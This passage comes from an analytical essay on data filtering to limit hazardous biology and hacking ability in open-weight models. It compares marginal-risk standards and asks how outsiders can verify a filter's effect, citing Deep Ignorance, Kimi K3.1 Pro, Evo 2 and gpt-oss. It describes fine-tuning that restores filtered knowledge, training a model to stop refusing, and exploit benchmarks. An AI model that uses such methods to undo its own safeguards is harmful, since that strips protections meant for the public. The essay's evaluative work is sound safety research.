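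The same precaution would matter more with truly dangerous material. A classifier that helps a developer find and delete dangerous documents will also help an attacker collect them. It does much of the sorting that O'Brien and colleagues expect to be an attacker's main difficulty. A developer filtering such material would have to keep the classifier or the source text private as well, and most large companies already keep their training data private. Their withheld documents would be harder to reconstruct, but outsiders would have less evidence for judging what the filter did.

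### Comparing a release with what is already open

The formula is a simple version of an approach that has become standard in debates about open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. An analyst specifies the threat, assesses the existing risk, assesses the existing defenses, gives evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found the research insufficient to characterize the added risk.

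O'Brien and colleagues' risk statement covers part of this by comparing their models with existing ones, but it doesn't describe a particular threat or the defenses against it. The comparison is enough when the baseline is much less capable than other open models, because releasing it doesn't give misusers a better tool than they already have. If the baseline were more capable than those models, a statement that left out the threat and the defenses would fall far short.

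In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should evaluate the risks of openness in terms of marginal risk. The 2026 edition still presents this as one approach, but warns that marginal risk is complex to estimate in practice and that small increases over successive releases can add up to a substantial one.

How hazardous a baseline looks depends heavily on which models count as already available. Kapoor and colleagues include closed models in the comparison, while O in the formula counts only open ones. Including closed models would make most baselines look less hazardous, because the strongest models are usually closed. But their developers can monitor users, block accounts and withdraw a model, so closed models are less dependable for a misuser than a downloaded copy. Giving closed models full weight would understate what a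 new open baseline adds.

### A moving comparison

O rises whenever someone releases a better open model, so the hazard of publishing a baseline depends partly on when it is published. In the invented frontier case, the baseline adds 20 points if the best open model scores 60, 10 points if it scores 70, and nothing if it scores 80. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts leading closed models less than a year ahead of leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If the same were true of dangerous biology, a baseline that matched the leading closed models would lose its lead within about a year.

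That may be too optimistic, because those benchmarks measure general ability. If developers of open models adopted the safety measure and began filtering out virology, their models could keep improving at programming and mathematics without gaining knowledge of dangerous biology. An unfiltered baseline could then remain the best available source of that knowledge for years.

Critics of marginal risk, which compares a model's danger with that of existing models, object that a moving standard is easy to meet. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it posed no "substantially" greater danger than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says this approach looks sensible but relies on a moving target, set by a company's internal framework without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open models of similar capability without presenting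 comparable evaluations. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls marginal risk generally sensible, but reports that some companies' safety policies now let them weaken their precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker precautions.

The more fundamental objection is that risk accumulates across releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses "baseline" to mean the point of comparison rather than an untreated model. It contrasts a world without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Under the second standard, each new model can appear only slightly more dangerous while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose the best open model scores 40 and five developers in turn publish baselines, each 4 points better than the last. Each developer can truthfully report a marginal hazard of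 4, but together they have raised the misuser's capability from 40 to 60.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and rejects the standard as anti-cooperative, arguing that developers should coordinate not to build systems with unacceptable risks at all. It adds that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's share of a catastrophic risk would still be large. The post also points out that a developer could make any increase look acceptable by dividing it into smaller steps. These increases would add up across developers. If ten companies each added 1% in a month, as the post imagines, the overall increase would be 10%.

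This argument is strong against publishing a baseline that is slightly better than the best open model, but much weaker against publishing one that is clearly worse. If the best open models score 60, publishing a hundred baselines that score 30 doesn't help a misuser, because each one adds nothing. The Deep Ignorance baseline appears to be clearly worse than the best open models. But a developer might report a small addition as zero, by overestimating the open models or by testing an ability in which the baseline is weak.

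Comparing each release with a fixed point, such as the best open model on a chosen date, would show how hazard accumulates. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed the threshold for release. But a fixed comparison can mislead someone deciding about a single model. If the fixed point is a person without AI who scores 20, the weak research baseline, which scores 30, appears to add 10 points of hazard, even though keeping it private would deprive a misuser of nothing. Developers could report both the effect of their own release and the total to which it contributes.

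Too much caution also has drawbacks. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that uncertain liability and vague standards put open models at a disadvantage and discourage developers from releasing capable ones. A rule against releasing any model with unwanted knowledge would have blocked the Deep Ignorance baseline without protecting anyone. Tse and colleagues would instead match scrutiny to a model's capability, with simplified evaluation for releases well below the closed frontier and intensive testing and outside audits for any that exceed it.

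When a developer publishes a baseline that scores above the best open model, it can undo the protection from other developers' filters as well as its own. Suppose the best open model scores 60, and a second developer has filtered a model that would have scored 78 down to 50. That filter keeps the highest score available to the public 18 points lower than it would otherwise be. Once the first developer publishes a baseline that scores 80, the second developer's filter no longer protects the public, because people can use the baseline instead.

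## Publishing the treated model and only reporting the comparison

A developer can keep the baseline from misusers by training and testing both versions, reporting both scores and releasing only the treated weights. The public keeps whatever protection the safety measure provides, and outsiders learn more than they would if the developer only said it had filtered its data. The approach also works for models that would be too dangerous to release unfiltered, so it can produce evidence about large models that published pairs are unlikely to cover. Its weakness is that outsiders have to take the baseline's score on trust.

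Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October 2026. It released the weights on 4 November under a license that lets people modify and redistribute the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the Deep Ignorance models. Moonshot wanted to limit the model's skill at hacking rather than its knowledge of biology.

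### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its post-training grew. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security-related text in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the trainer adjusts the model's weights to favor successful attempts. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

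Moonshot compared the result with a version that had kept the security material. The Indian Express calls it a "similar version", and Maier calls it a checkpoint trained without the data removal. Neither specifies whether the two versions had the same amount of training, or whether Moonshot replaced the data it removed. Because Moonshot changed the text and the tasks together, the comparison also can't separate their effects.

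Moonshot's filter also came late in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which had already been released with open weights. Whatever K3 had learned about security was presumably still in the weights when the filtered stages began. The result therefore can't support a claim that the model lacks a body of knowledge. It can support the claim that the model is less capable than it would have been without the filter, which is the only one of the two that Moonshot makes.

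### What the exploit test measures

The reported scores come from an in-house test called xdev-bench-hard, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model works as an agent, so it can run tools and act over many steps. It receives a program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program with the usual protections against attack switched on. It has three attempts to solve each task by making the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The targets include the Linux kernel, Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and JavaScriptCore, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

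Scores for the two versions and three other models appear in Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and in IT之家's Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The last column of the table is an inference, explained below.

| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if there are 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro with the security data (private) | 90.5% | 19 |
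| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Nobody guesses a working exploit, so the chance score is about zero and the removed share is 9.5/90.5, or roughly a tenth. The share of tasks the model fails has meanwhile doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters more depends on the attack. A misuser who can choose among many vulnerable programs would hardly notice the difference. One who had to exploit five particular flaws in a row would succeed about 61% of the time with the private version and 35% with the released one, if success on each flaw were independent. (It probably isn't, since a model that fails on one kernel flaw is likely to fail on similar ones.)

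The drop looks smaller beside the gain from K3. The new training raised the score by 57 points with the security data and by 48 without it, so removing the data prevented about a sixth of the increase. O'Brien thinks the results on Moonshot's private benchmarks look rather weak, and points out that headlines about the company curbing its model's hacking ability left this out.

The effect may be small partly because the test supplies so much information. The filtered Deep Ignorance models also did well when the prompt contained the relevant passage. Writing an exploit requires some specialist facts, but much of the work is reading code, guessing what a program will do and trying again when an attempt fails. General coding practice teaches these skills. In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Colville writes that Moonshot's team drew a similar conclusion, and that better general coding data also improved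 the model's hacking. Colville infers that filtering slows the growth of this ability but can't stop it while general coding keeps improving.

The test may also understate the effect, because the private version scored close to the maximum. It might have beaten the released model by much more on harder flaws. Two other exploit tests leave more room to show a difference, since the released model scores 74.7% on ExploitBench and 20.7% on ExploitGym, but IT之家's table has no score for the private version on either.

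### A difference of perhaps two tasks

Each of the five scores in the table matches a whole number of tasks out of 21. A random score would do so only about one time in 50, so five matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The true number of tasks could be a multiple of 21, but with 42 tasks, for example, every model would have had to solve an even number. Most likely, the private version solved 19 of 21 tasks and the released version solved 17.

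With 21 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 10.7 points, using the same formula as for the biology scores. The 95% interval is roughly −11 to 30 points, so the filter might have removed a third of the ability or none of it. With 42 tasks, the standard error would still be 7.6 points. By this calculation, the test would need about 100 tasks to distinguish a gap of 9.5 points from zero.

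As with the biology scores, the true error is probably smaller, because both versions attempted the same tasks. The best case for Moonshot is that the versions agreed on 19 tasks and only the private one solved the other two. But if the filter had no effect and each version was equally likely to be the one that solved each of those two tasks, the private version would solve both a quarter of the time. The evidence for the rise from K3 is stronger, because the difference is ten tasks, or 48 points, with a standard error of about 13 points.

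The filter may still have worked, since removing practice at a skill should make a model worse at it, and the result points in that direction. But "81.0% against 90.5%" sounds far more precise than it is. Moonshot could make the comparison more informative without releasing the private version. It could publish the number of tasks and which ones each version solved, repeat the test several times, and report both versions' scores on public benchmarks.

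### Moonshot's reason for holding back

Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, it adds that K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that access to this capability should widen gradually.

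The marginal-hazard formula counts only models that people can already download. On Moonshot's own test, the best of these is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Constantin describes as a rival open model. It scored 85.7%, higher than the released K3.1 Pro's 81.0%, so publishing K3.1 Pro did not raise the best open score. On these figures, withholding the private version prevented very little, because publishing it would have raised the best open score by 90.5 − 85.7 = 4.8 points. That difference is one task out of 21, and about half the measured effect of the filter.

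Other results cast doubt on DeepSeek's lead. Colville reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave K3.1 Pro the highest score of any open-weight model on its cyber benchmarks. The company also found that the model refused none of the questions on safety grounds, so someone misusing it would not need to get around refusals to use whatever ability it has. If K3.1 Pro is the strongest open model at hacking, its release raised the highest level of hacking ability available in an open model, despite the filter. Publishing the private version would then have raised that level further, by as much as the filter had reduced the model's ability.

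Setting a record among open models doesn't break Moonshot's rule, because "absolute frontier" includes closed models. K3.1 Pro scores 74.7% on ExploitBench, below Claude Fable 5.1 (83.0%), Claude Opus 5.5 (91.0%) and GPT-6 Astra (100%). Anthropic and OpenAI released all three in September 2026, so these scores can't show that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that had been public for three months. Colville puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 only three percentage points ahead of K3.1 Pro on one important benchmark.

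The rule may not have required the filter. If the security data also added 9.5 points on ExploitBench, the private version would have scored about 84%, slightly above Fable 5.1 and well below the other two. Moonshot could have released it under a rule based on the best closed model, but it would have counted as a new hazard under a rule based on open models.

### What the released weights let outsiders check

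| Question | Can outsiders answer it from the released weights? |
|---|---|
| How good is the released model at hacking? | Yes, with any test they choose |
| Did Moonshot release the same model that it tested? | Partly, by comparing the weights with the hosted version on public tests |
| How much did removing the data lower the score? | No |
| Did the two versions differ only in the security data? | No |
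| Would a different test show a larger or smaller effect? | No, because they can run it on only one version |

Testing the released model is laborious but feasible for specialists. IT之家 estimates that the weights take up 5.6 terabytes at full precision, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which is too large for ordinary home computers. The security company Irregular tested K3, a model of the same size, on hardware it controlled. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, covers tests ranging from single technical tasks to open-ended searches for flaws in real targets.

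NIST, the US standards agency, reports another test of K3, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, an earlier open model, and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The test did not require a second version of K3. A company deciding how quickly to patch its servers needs to know the released model's ability, and knowing what K3.1 Pro might have been with more security data would not help.

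The size of the filter's effect matters to other developers considering copying it and to anyone deciding how much credit Moonshot deserves for using it. The only related model they can download is K3, and comparing it with K3.1 Pro wrongly suggests that removing the data made the model more dangerous, because hacking skill rose by 48 points between the two. That rise came from the other training Moonshot added.

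Outsiders who correct for this by subtracting the improvement in general coding still don't get a usable estimate of the filter's effect, because the result depends on which coding test they choose. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers practical work on a computer's command line, kv.by reports scores of 13% for K3 and 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, so hacking improved by 5 points less than coding. On Moonshot's in-house test of long coding projects, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%, so hacking improved by 42 points more than coding.

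Outsiders also can't confirm the match. Maier notes that the announcement gives no information about training data or computing power. Moonshot ran reinforcement learning jointly across hundreds of subjects, so removing one either shortened the run or left more practice for the rest. If the run was shorter, part of the 9.5 points could come from less training overall. If other coding tasks replaced the removed subject, they may have made up for some of the lost security practice. Neither account mentions a repeat run to measure chance variation.

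A developer has the most freedom in choosing the test. Suppose a filter has no effect, and a developer tries three tests of 21 tasks each and reports only the one most favorable to the filter. If the two versions' results are independent, the reported gap will favor the filter by about 9 points on average. There is no sign that Moonshot did this, and its result is somewhat credible because a company advertising a powerful safety measure would be unlikely to pick a test on which the treated model still solves four tasks in five. But this reasoning depends on a guess about the company's motives, which outsiders would not need if they could run their own tests on both versions.

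### Biology models without an unfiltered twin

Developers of biology models had published filtered models without their unfiltered baselines before Moonshot did. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale released a small open version of ESM3, a model that learns from protein sequences and structures much as a language model learns from text. In *Simulating 500 Million Years of Evolution with a Language Model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) explain that they removed viral proteins and proteins linked to officially listed pathogens and toxins before training it. They also trained an unfiltered version with the same amount of computation, which they used in some of their comparisons but did not release.

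Outsiders can check ESM3 more easily than K3.1 Pro because ESM3's main test is public. In this test, a model predicts how mutations change what a protein can do, and the predictions are compared with laboratory measurements. Hayes and colleagues found that the open ESM3 model did much worse on viral proteins than an older statistical method, but roughly matched ESM2, an earlier open model, on other proteins. Anyone can repeat this with the released weights. The older method's results show that the viral measurements are predictable, so the test questions don't explain ESM3's poor results. They don't show how well ESM3 would have done with viral proteins in its training data.

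In *Genome Modeling and Design Across All Domains of Life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) describe a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners. They excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. They published that data along with the weights, so outsiders can search it for viruses that should have been excluded. Outsiders can't check Moonshot's account of what it removed in this way. Brixi and colleagues also reported that Evo 2 was bad at predicting the excluded viruses' DNA, and that its predictions about mutations in human viruses were close to random.

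Evo 2 has no published unfiltered twin, but its training data did include viruses that infect bacteria. Outsiders can therefore compare its performance on viruses it read about with its performance on viruses it did not. If it does well on the first group, the model is not simply weak at everything. The excluded viruses could still be harder for any model, and a second open model that had no such exclusion can help with that. Let K be a model's score on the kept subject and X its score on the excluded one. An estimate of the effect is then

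(K − X for the filtered model) − (K − X for the other model).

Suppose the filtered model scores 60 on the kept viruses and 30 on the excluded ones, while the other model scores 50 and 40. The gaps are 30 and 10, which puts the effect at 20 points. This estimate is valid only if the two models would have had the same gap without the exclusion, and models that differ in size and design may not. The assumption is more believable for two groups of viruses than for hacking and general coding, where the choice of coding test changed the estimate by nearly 50 points. A matched baseline would make the assumption unnecessary.

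Outsiders can also test an exclusion's durability without access to the baseline model. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, found that further training could restore some of the ability that the exclusion had kept out of Evo 2, which shows that the exclusion is not permanent. They could not measure how much of the missing ability had come back because they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

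## Substitutes for publishing a dangerous baseline

A developer can withhold a dangerous baseline and still let outsiders check more than Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The developer could publish a small, harmless matched pair made with the same filter, lend the large baseline to a few trusted testers, or publish instructions for training it. It could also release the baseline once better open models exist.

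### A small pair in place of a large one

Anyone who downloads a small matched pair can confirm that the filter worked on small models. The pair is evidence about the large model only if the filter's effect stays the same as models grow, or changes in a way that outsiders can predict.

The small pair also needs to be made with the same filter as the large model. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that the results of filtering may depend on the details of how it is done. In their reading, removing text on a whole field of science builds fairly durable safeguards, while removing text on a niche topic does not. A small pair made with a broad virology filter would therefore be poor evidence about a large model whose developer removed only papers on a few viruses.

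Small models may also know too little to serve as stand-ins. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their smaller unfiltered models scored so low on medical exams that the researchers couldn't tell whether filtering had any effect. Even the largest did poorly after training on ordinary web text, so the researchers switched to a more educational selection. A stand-in has to be strong enough to learn the subject but too weak to help a misuser. The Deep Ignorance baseline meets both conditions, though it barely meets the first.

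In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool, so both models had the same number of training documents without the repetition that Deep Ignorance needed.

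At the filter setting Anthropic chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Chance is 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the baseline's 8.7 points above chance, or 33%. If the margins are standard errors, the 95% range for that share is about 22% to 44%. The losses look similar for the two main filtered Deep Ignorance models, at 46% and 42% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, but those models are compared with a much stronger baseline. After a correction for guessing, the Deep Ignorance baseline scored 37%, against about 12% for Anthropic's.

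Comparing the pairs also revealed that a filter had failed even though its classifiers scored well. Chen and colleagues first tested the classifiers on example documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A classifier that prompted Claude to judge each document scored 0.96 on F1, which combines how much harmful text a classifier catches with how often its alarms are right. A small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when the researchers used both in sequence to filter training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the baseline. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. If a developer had published only the classifiers' scores, readers could not have known that the filter failed.

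Chen and colleagues describe the model size only as "medium" and leave fine-tuning attacks to later work. Their result supports filtering in general but doesn't show how its effect changes with model size.

### What changes as models grow

Rathi and Radford provide the most direct evidence on model size. They trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to keep out medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. One method removed whole documents. Another, token removal, replaced only the medical words and word-pieces with a placeholder.

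They measured how well each model predicted medical articles, then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. The slowdown is

computation spent on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same result.

Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. The larger figure is rather uncertain. If the training text grew in proportion to model size, the largest baseline used only about 870 times as much computation as the smallest, so a 7,000-fold slowdown depends on estimating how an unfiltered model smaller than any in the series would have performed.

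Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered baseline. Larger models, however, needed less of this text relative to the compute used to train them originally. A small pair of models could therefore understate how much filtering sets back a large model and overstate how well the filtering resists fine-tuning attacks.

The total computation an attacker needs may still rise with model size. Suppose undoing the filter takes 10% of the original training computation for a small model, and 2% for a model that took 100 times as much computation to train. The percentage is five times smaller for the larger model, but the attack takes 20 times as much computation. A developer would need to report both the percentage and the total to show this.

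Filtering's advantage over unlearning also depends on the kind of filter. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, an unlearning method, and 13 times as many after token removal. O'Brien and colleagues filtered whole documents and reported more than a tenfold advantage over earlier safeguards. The 1.5-fold result is much weaker support for document filtering, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the teams tried to restore knowledge of different subjects and compared filtering with different methods.

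Larger models might also recover a removed subject without an attack, by learning from the relevant text a filter misses. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

A capable model might work out missing facts from related material that the filter allowed. The 1.8-billion-parameter models showed little sign of this. They almost always used medical words incorrectly, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. But this is weak evidence that a model a thousand times larger would also fail to work out the missing facts, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data in practice.

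Whether a data filter helps can depend on scale, which is another reason not to rely on tests at one model size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough computation, training on a whole pool of web text can work better than filtering out the low-quality part. A test on small models alone would have favored the filter. The paper studied ordinary quality filters and doesn't cover hazardous knowledge.

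### OpenAI's contrary result

The main evidence against filtering comes from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI says in the model card that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the pretraining data, using filters built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

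Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss, whose biology data had been halved, with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved and that scored about the same on general science and mathematics. They trained both models to stop refusing, using the same examples, and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two performed about equally. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They also saw a possible benefit, since attackers might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

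Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective. The comparison supports little more than that, because the models are not a matched pair, and any difference in size, training text or later training could have hidden the filter's effect. Wallace and colleagues also don't say whether o4-mini had the same hazard filter. If it did, they tested only the halving of the biology data, which is a mild treatment because a fact that appears in 1,000 documents would still appear in about 500.

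| Study | What developers removed | Model size | Matched pair? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Medical text | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Yes, at several sizes | Larger effect on larger models |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text on biological threats | 6.9 billion | Yes, at one size | Cloze score fell to chance |
| Chen and colleagues | Text on weapons of mass destruction | "Medium" | Yes, at one reported size | Removed share of 33% |
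| Wallace and colleagues | Hazardous text, and about half of some biology data | 120 billion (gpt-oss) | No | No visible effect |

The largest model in the table has the weakest control. Its result could mean that filtering stops working at scale, that OpenAI's filter was too mild, or that o4-mini was the wrong comparison. OpenAI could have narrowed down these explanations by training a few pairs of small models, one with the same filter and one without.

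### Several sizes instead of one

A single small pair gives the filter's effect at one size and no information about the trend. With pairs at several sizes, outsiders can fit a line to the results and extend it to the large model. Let x be the logarithm of model size, k the number of pairs and s the error in each pair's measured effect. If the effect follows a straight line in x, the error in the prediction at x₀ is

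s × √[1/k + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²],

where x̄ is the average of the sizes tested, on the same logarithmic scale. The table assumes that s is 2 points.

| Pairs trained (billions of parameters) | Error when predicting for 26 billion | Error when predicting for 1.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | No estimate of the trend | No estimate of the trend |
| 1.6 and 6.4 | 4.5 points | 12.8 points |
| 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 and 6.4 | 2.4 points | 5.0 points |

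If training text grows in proportion to model size, computation grows with the square of size, and the three smaller pairs together need about 7% as much computation as the largest pair. The smallest models would probably score near chance on an exam, so the series needs a measure that works at every size, such as how well a model predicts scientific articles.

A straight line always fits two points, so at least three sizes are needed to detect a bend. Even four sizes can't rule out a change beyond the largest pair, and a model with 1.6 trillion parameters is 250 times as large as that pair, so the errors in the table are minimums.

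Outsiders can test half of such a prediction, because the developer releases the large treated model. They can use the small treated models to predict its score, then measure it. An error of ten points would leave them little reason to trust the same method for the large baseline, while an accurate result would make the baseline prediction more believable, though not certain. The developer should release the version of the large model from before any training in conversation or refusal, since the small models would lack that training.

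O'Brien and colleagues suggest future work on scaling trends, which could help developers judge how well filtering carries over to stronger models. Rathi and Radford's series is a start, but it covers medicine rather than biological threats, and its largest model is much smaller than the models that cause concern.

### Lending the baseline to outside testers

Government institutes already test models in forms that the public can't use. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the institutes compared it with leading closed US models whose system-level safeguards they had disabled.

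One of the tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It tracks how far a model gets, from reaching the vulnerable code to running code of the attacker's choosing.

| Model | Average score | Tasks in which it ran code of its choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models, safeguards off | 76.2% | 20 of 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 |

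Members of the public who tried this on the US models would have run into the safeguards, and couldn't have told whether a model lacked the skill or the developer had blocked its answers. The institutes could measure the underlying ability and publish the scores without giving anyone else access to it.

An institute with both a baseline and a treated model could do the same for a training filter. Its evidence could even be better than that from a public pair, because it could use questions too hazardous to publish, like the 122 that Li and colleagues kept private. Only the testers would have direct evidence, so everyone else would have to trust their competence and independence, as well as the developer's account of how it trained the baseline.

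The K3 assessment can't show what a filter does, because K3 differs from the US models in almost every respect. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at hacking may come from a gap in its training data. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little on the subject, much as if someone had filtered it out. This guess is reasonable, but it relies on an unproven accusation, and checking it would require a second K3 trained with the missing material.

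What testers can learn depends on their access. If they can only send questions to the two models, they can measure the gap in scores. They need to fine-tune both models to find out how quickly the treated one relearns the subject. They need the weights and intermediate checkpoints to investigate whether the models match, but each extra copy of the weights makes theft more likely. The institute could run the models on the developer's computers, which would reduce that risk but give the developer more control over the test.

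Limited access affected the K3 assessment too. TechInformed reports that the institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how they had to host the model. Their overall estimate of its ability had a wider margin of error because it relied on ExploitBench alone. A small test would be a particular problem for a matched pair because the two models' scores may differ only modestly. If results are independent and scores are near 50% on 41 pass-or-fail tasks, the scores have to differ by about 22 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

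To keep testers' expectations from biasing the comparison, the developer could also label the models A and B, and the institute could publish its scores before learning which one had the filter. This wouldn't stop a developer from supplying an artificially strong baseline.

### Why a twin is harder to supply

Testing a model without its outer safeguards takes little preparation, because these safeguards are usually separate programs that check requests and answers. The developer can switch them off for one account and leave them on for everyone else. Both versions use the same weights, so they are perfectly matched, and there is no additional dangerous model to steal.

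A filter applied before training can't be switched off in the finished model, so to supply the baseline, the developer has to train a second model on the unfiltered text and repeat every later stage, including the training that makes it follow instructions. The developer must also store and guard a model that it has no commercial reason to keep. A developer that filters only in the last stages, as Moonshot did, has less to repeat.

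OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss took an amount of work between these two. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing and specialist data, to estimate the worst that an attacker could do. They kept the fine-tuned weights private and worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, to run four outside tests. On average, the most capable versions scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with browsing.

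METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method (METR, 2025). OpenAI initially gave METR and other reviewers materials that included an early draft of the paper with preliminary results. Reviewers can find flaws in a procedure from such materials, but they have to trust the measurements.

These outside checks show that a developer can involve other organizations in testing a dangerous model without releasing it. They did not measure the effect of OpenAI's filter, because the ordinary and fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss came from the same filtered pretraining. Measuring that effect would have required another pretraining run without the filter.

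### Publishing the recipe

Outsiders with a complete recipe can train the baseline themselves. This can give them stronger evidence than a published pair would, because they don't have to rely on the developer's account of how it made the baseline. They can also train several copies and measure how much results vary between runs.

O'Brien and colleagues published most of what such a project needs, including the full training settings. Each of their runs took 3.14 × 10²² operations, and their H100 chips averaged 558 trillion operations a second. One full run therefore takes

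3.14 × 10²² / (558 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 15,600 chip-hours.

Assuming a chip rents for $2 to $4 an hour, retraining one 6.9-billion-parameter model costs about $31,000 to $63,000. The project's computing contract implied a ceiling of about $110,000 per run, which may also reflect failed runs, idle time or a higher price. At $3 an hour, a well-funded university group could train ten baselines for about $470,000.

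Frontier developers rarely disclose how much computation they use, so the next table uses round numbers for the larger runs as illustrations. The table assumes the same chips running at the same speed, at $3 an hour.

| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Deep Ignorance model | 3.14 × 10²² | 15,600 | $47,000 |
| Illustrative large run | 10²⁵ | 5 million | $15 million |
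| Illustrative frontier run | 10²⁶ | 50 million | $149 million |
| Illustrative larger frontier run | 10²⁷ | 498 million | $1.5 billion |

These figures leave out staff, failed experiments and the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, all of which would cost more for a frontier model.

The cost of training a frontier baseline from a recipe would stop most misusers. Wallace and colleagues modeled a sophisticated attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars but without the ability to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The cost would also stop nearly every university and non-profit that might want to check the filter. A recipe is most useful to testers when the model is cheap to train, but such a model is usually weak enough to publish anyway. Competitors and governments are the most likely to use the recipe for a frontier model.

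The recipe may also have to reveal what the filter removed from the treated model's training data, because outsiders can't reproduce the baseline without that text. If all of it came from a public web collection, the developer can name the collection and let others skip the filtering step. If the developer bought or wrote some of the text, it has to share hazardous documents or accept that nobody can reproduce the baseline exactly.

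A cheaper version is possible when the filter affects only the end of training. The developer could publish a checkpoint from just before that point, with instructions for the remaining stages, and outsiders would train both versions from that checkpoint. In Deep Ignorance, the final annealing stage used 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, so repeating it takes about 1,400 chip-hours, or roughly $4,300 at the assumed price. This method would show only the effect of filtering that stage. It would also be unsuitable if the checkpoint already contained the dangerous knowledge, because publishing the checkpoint would release much of what the developer wanted to withhold.

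### Releasing the baseline later

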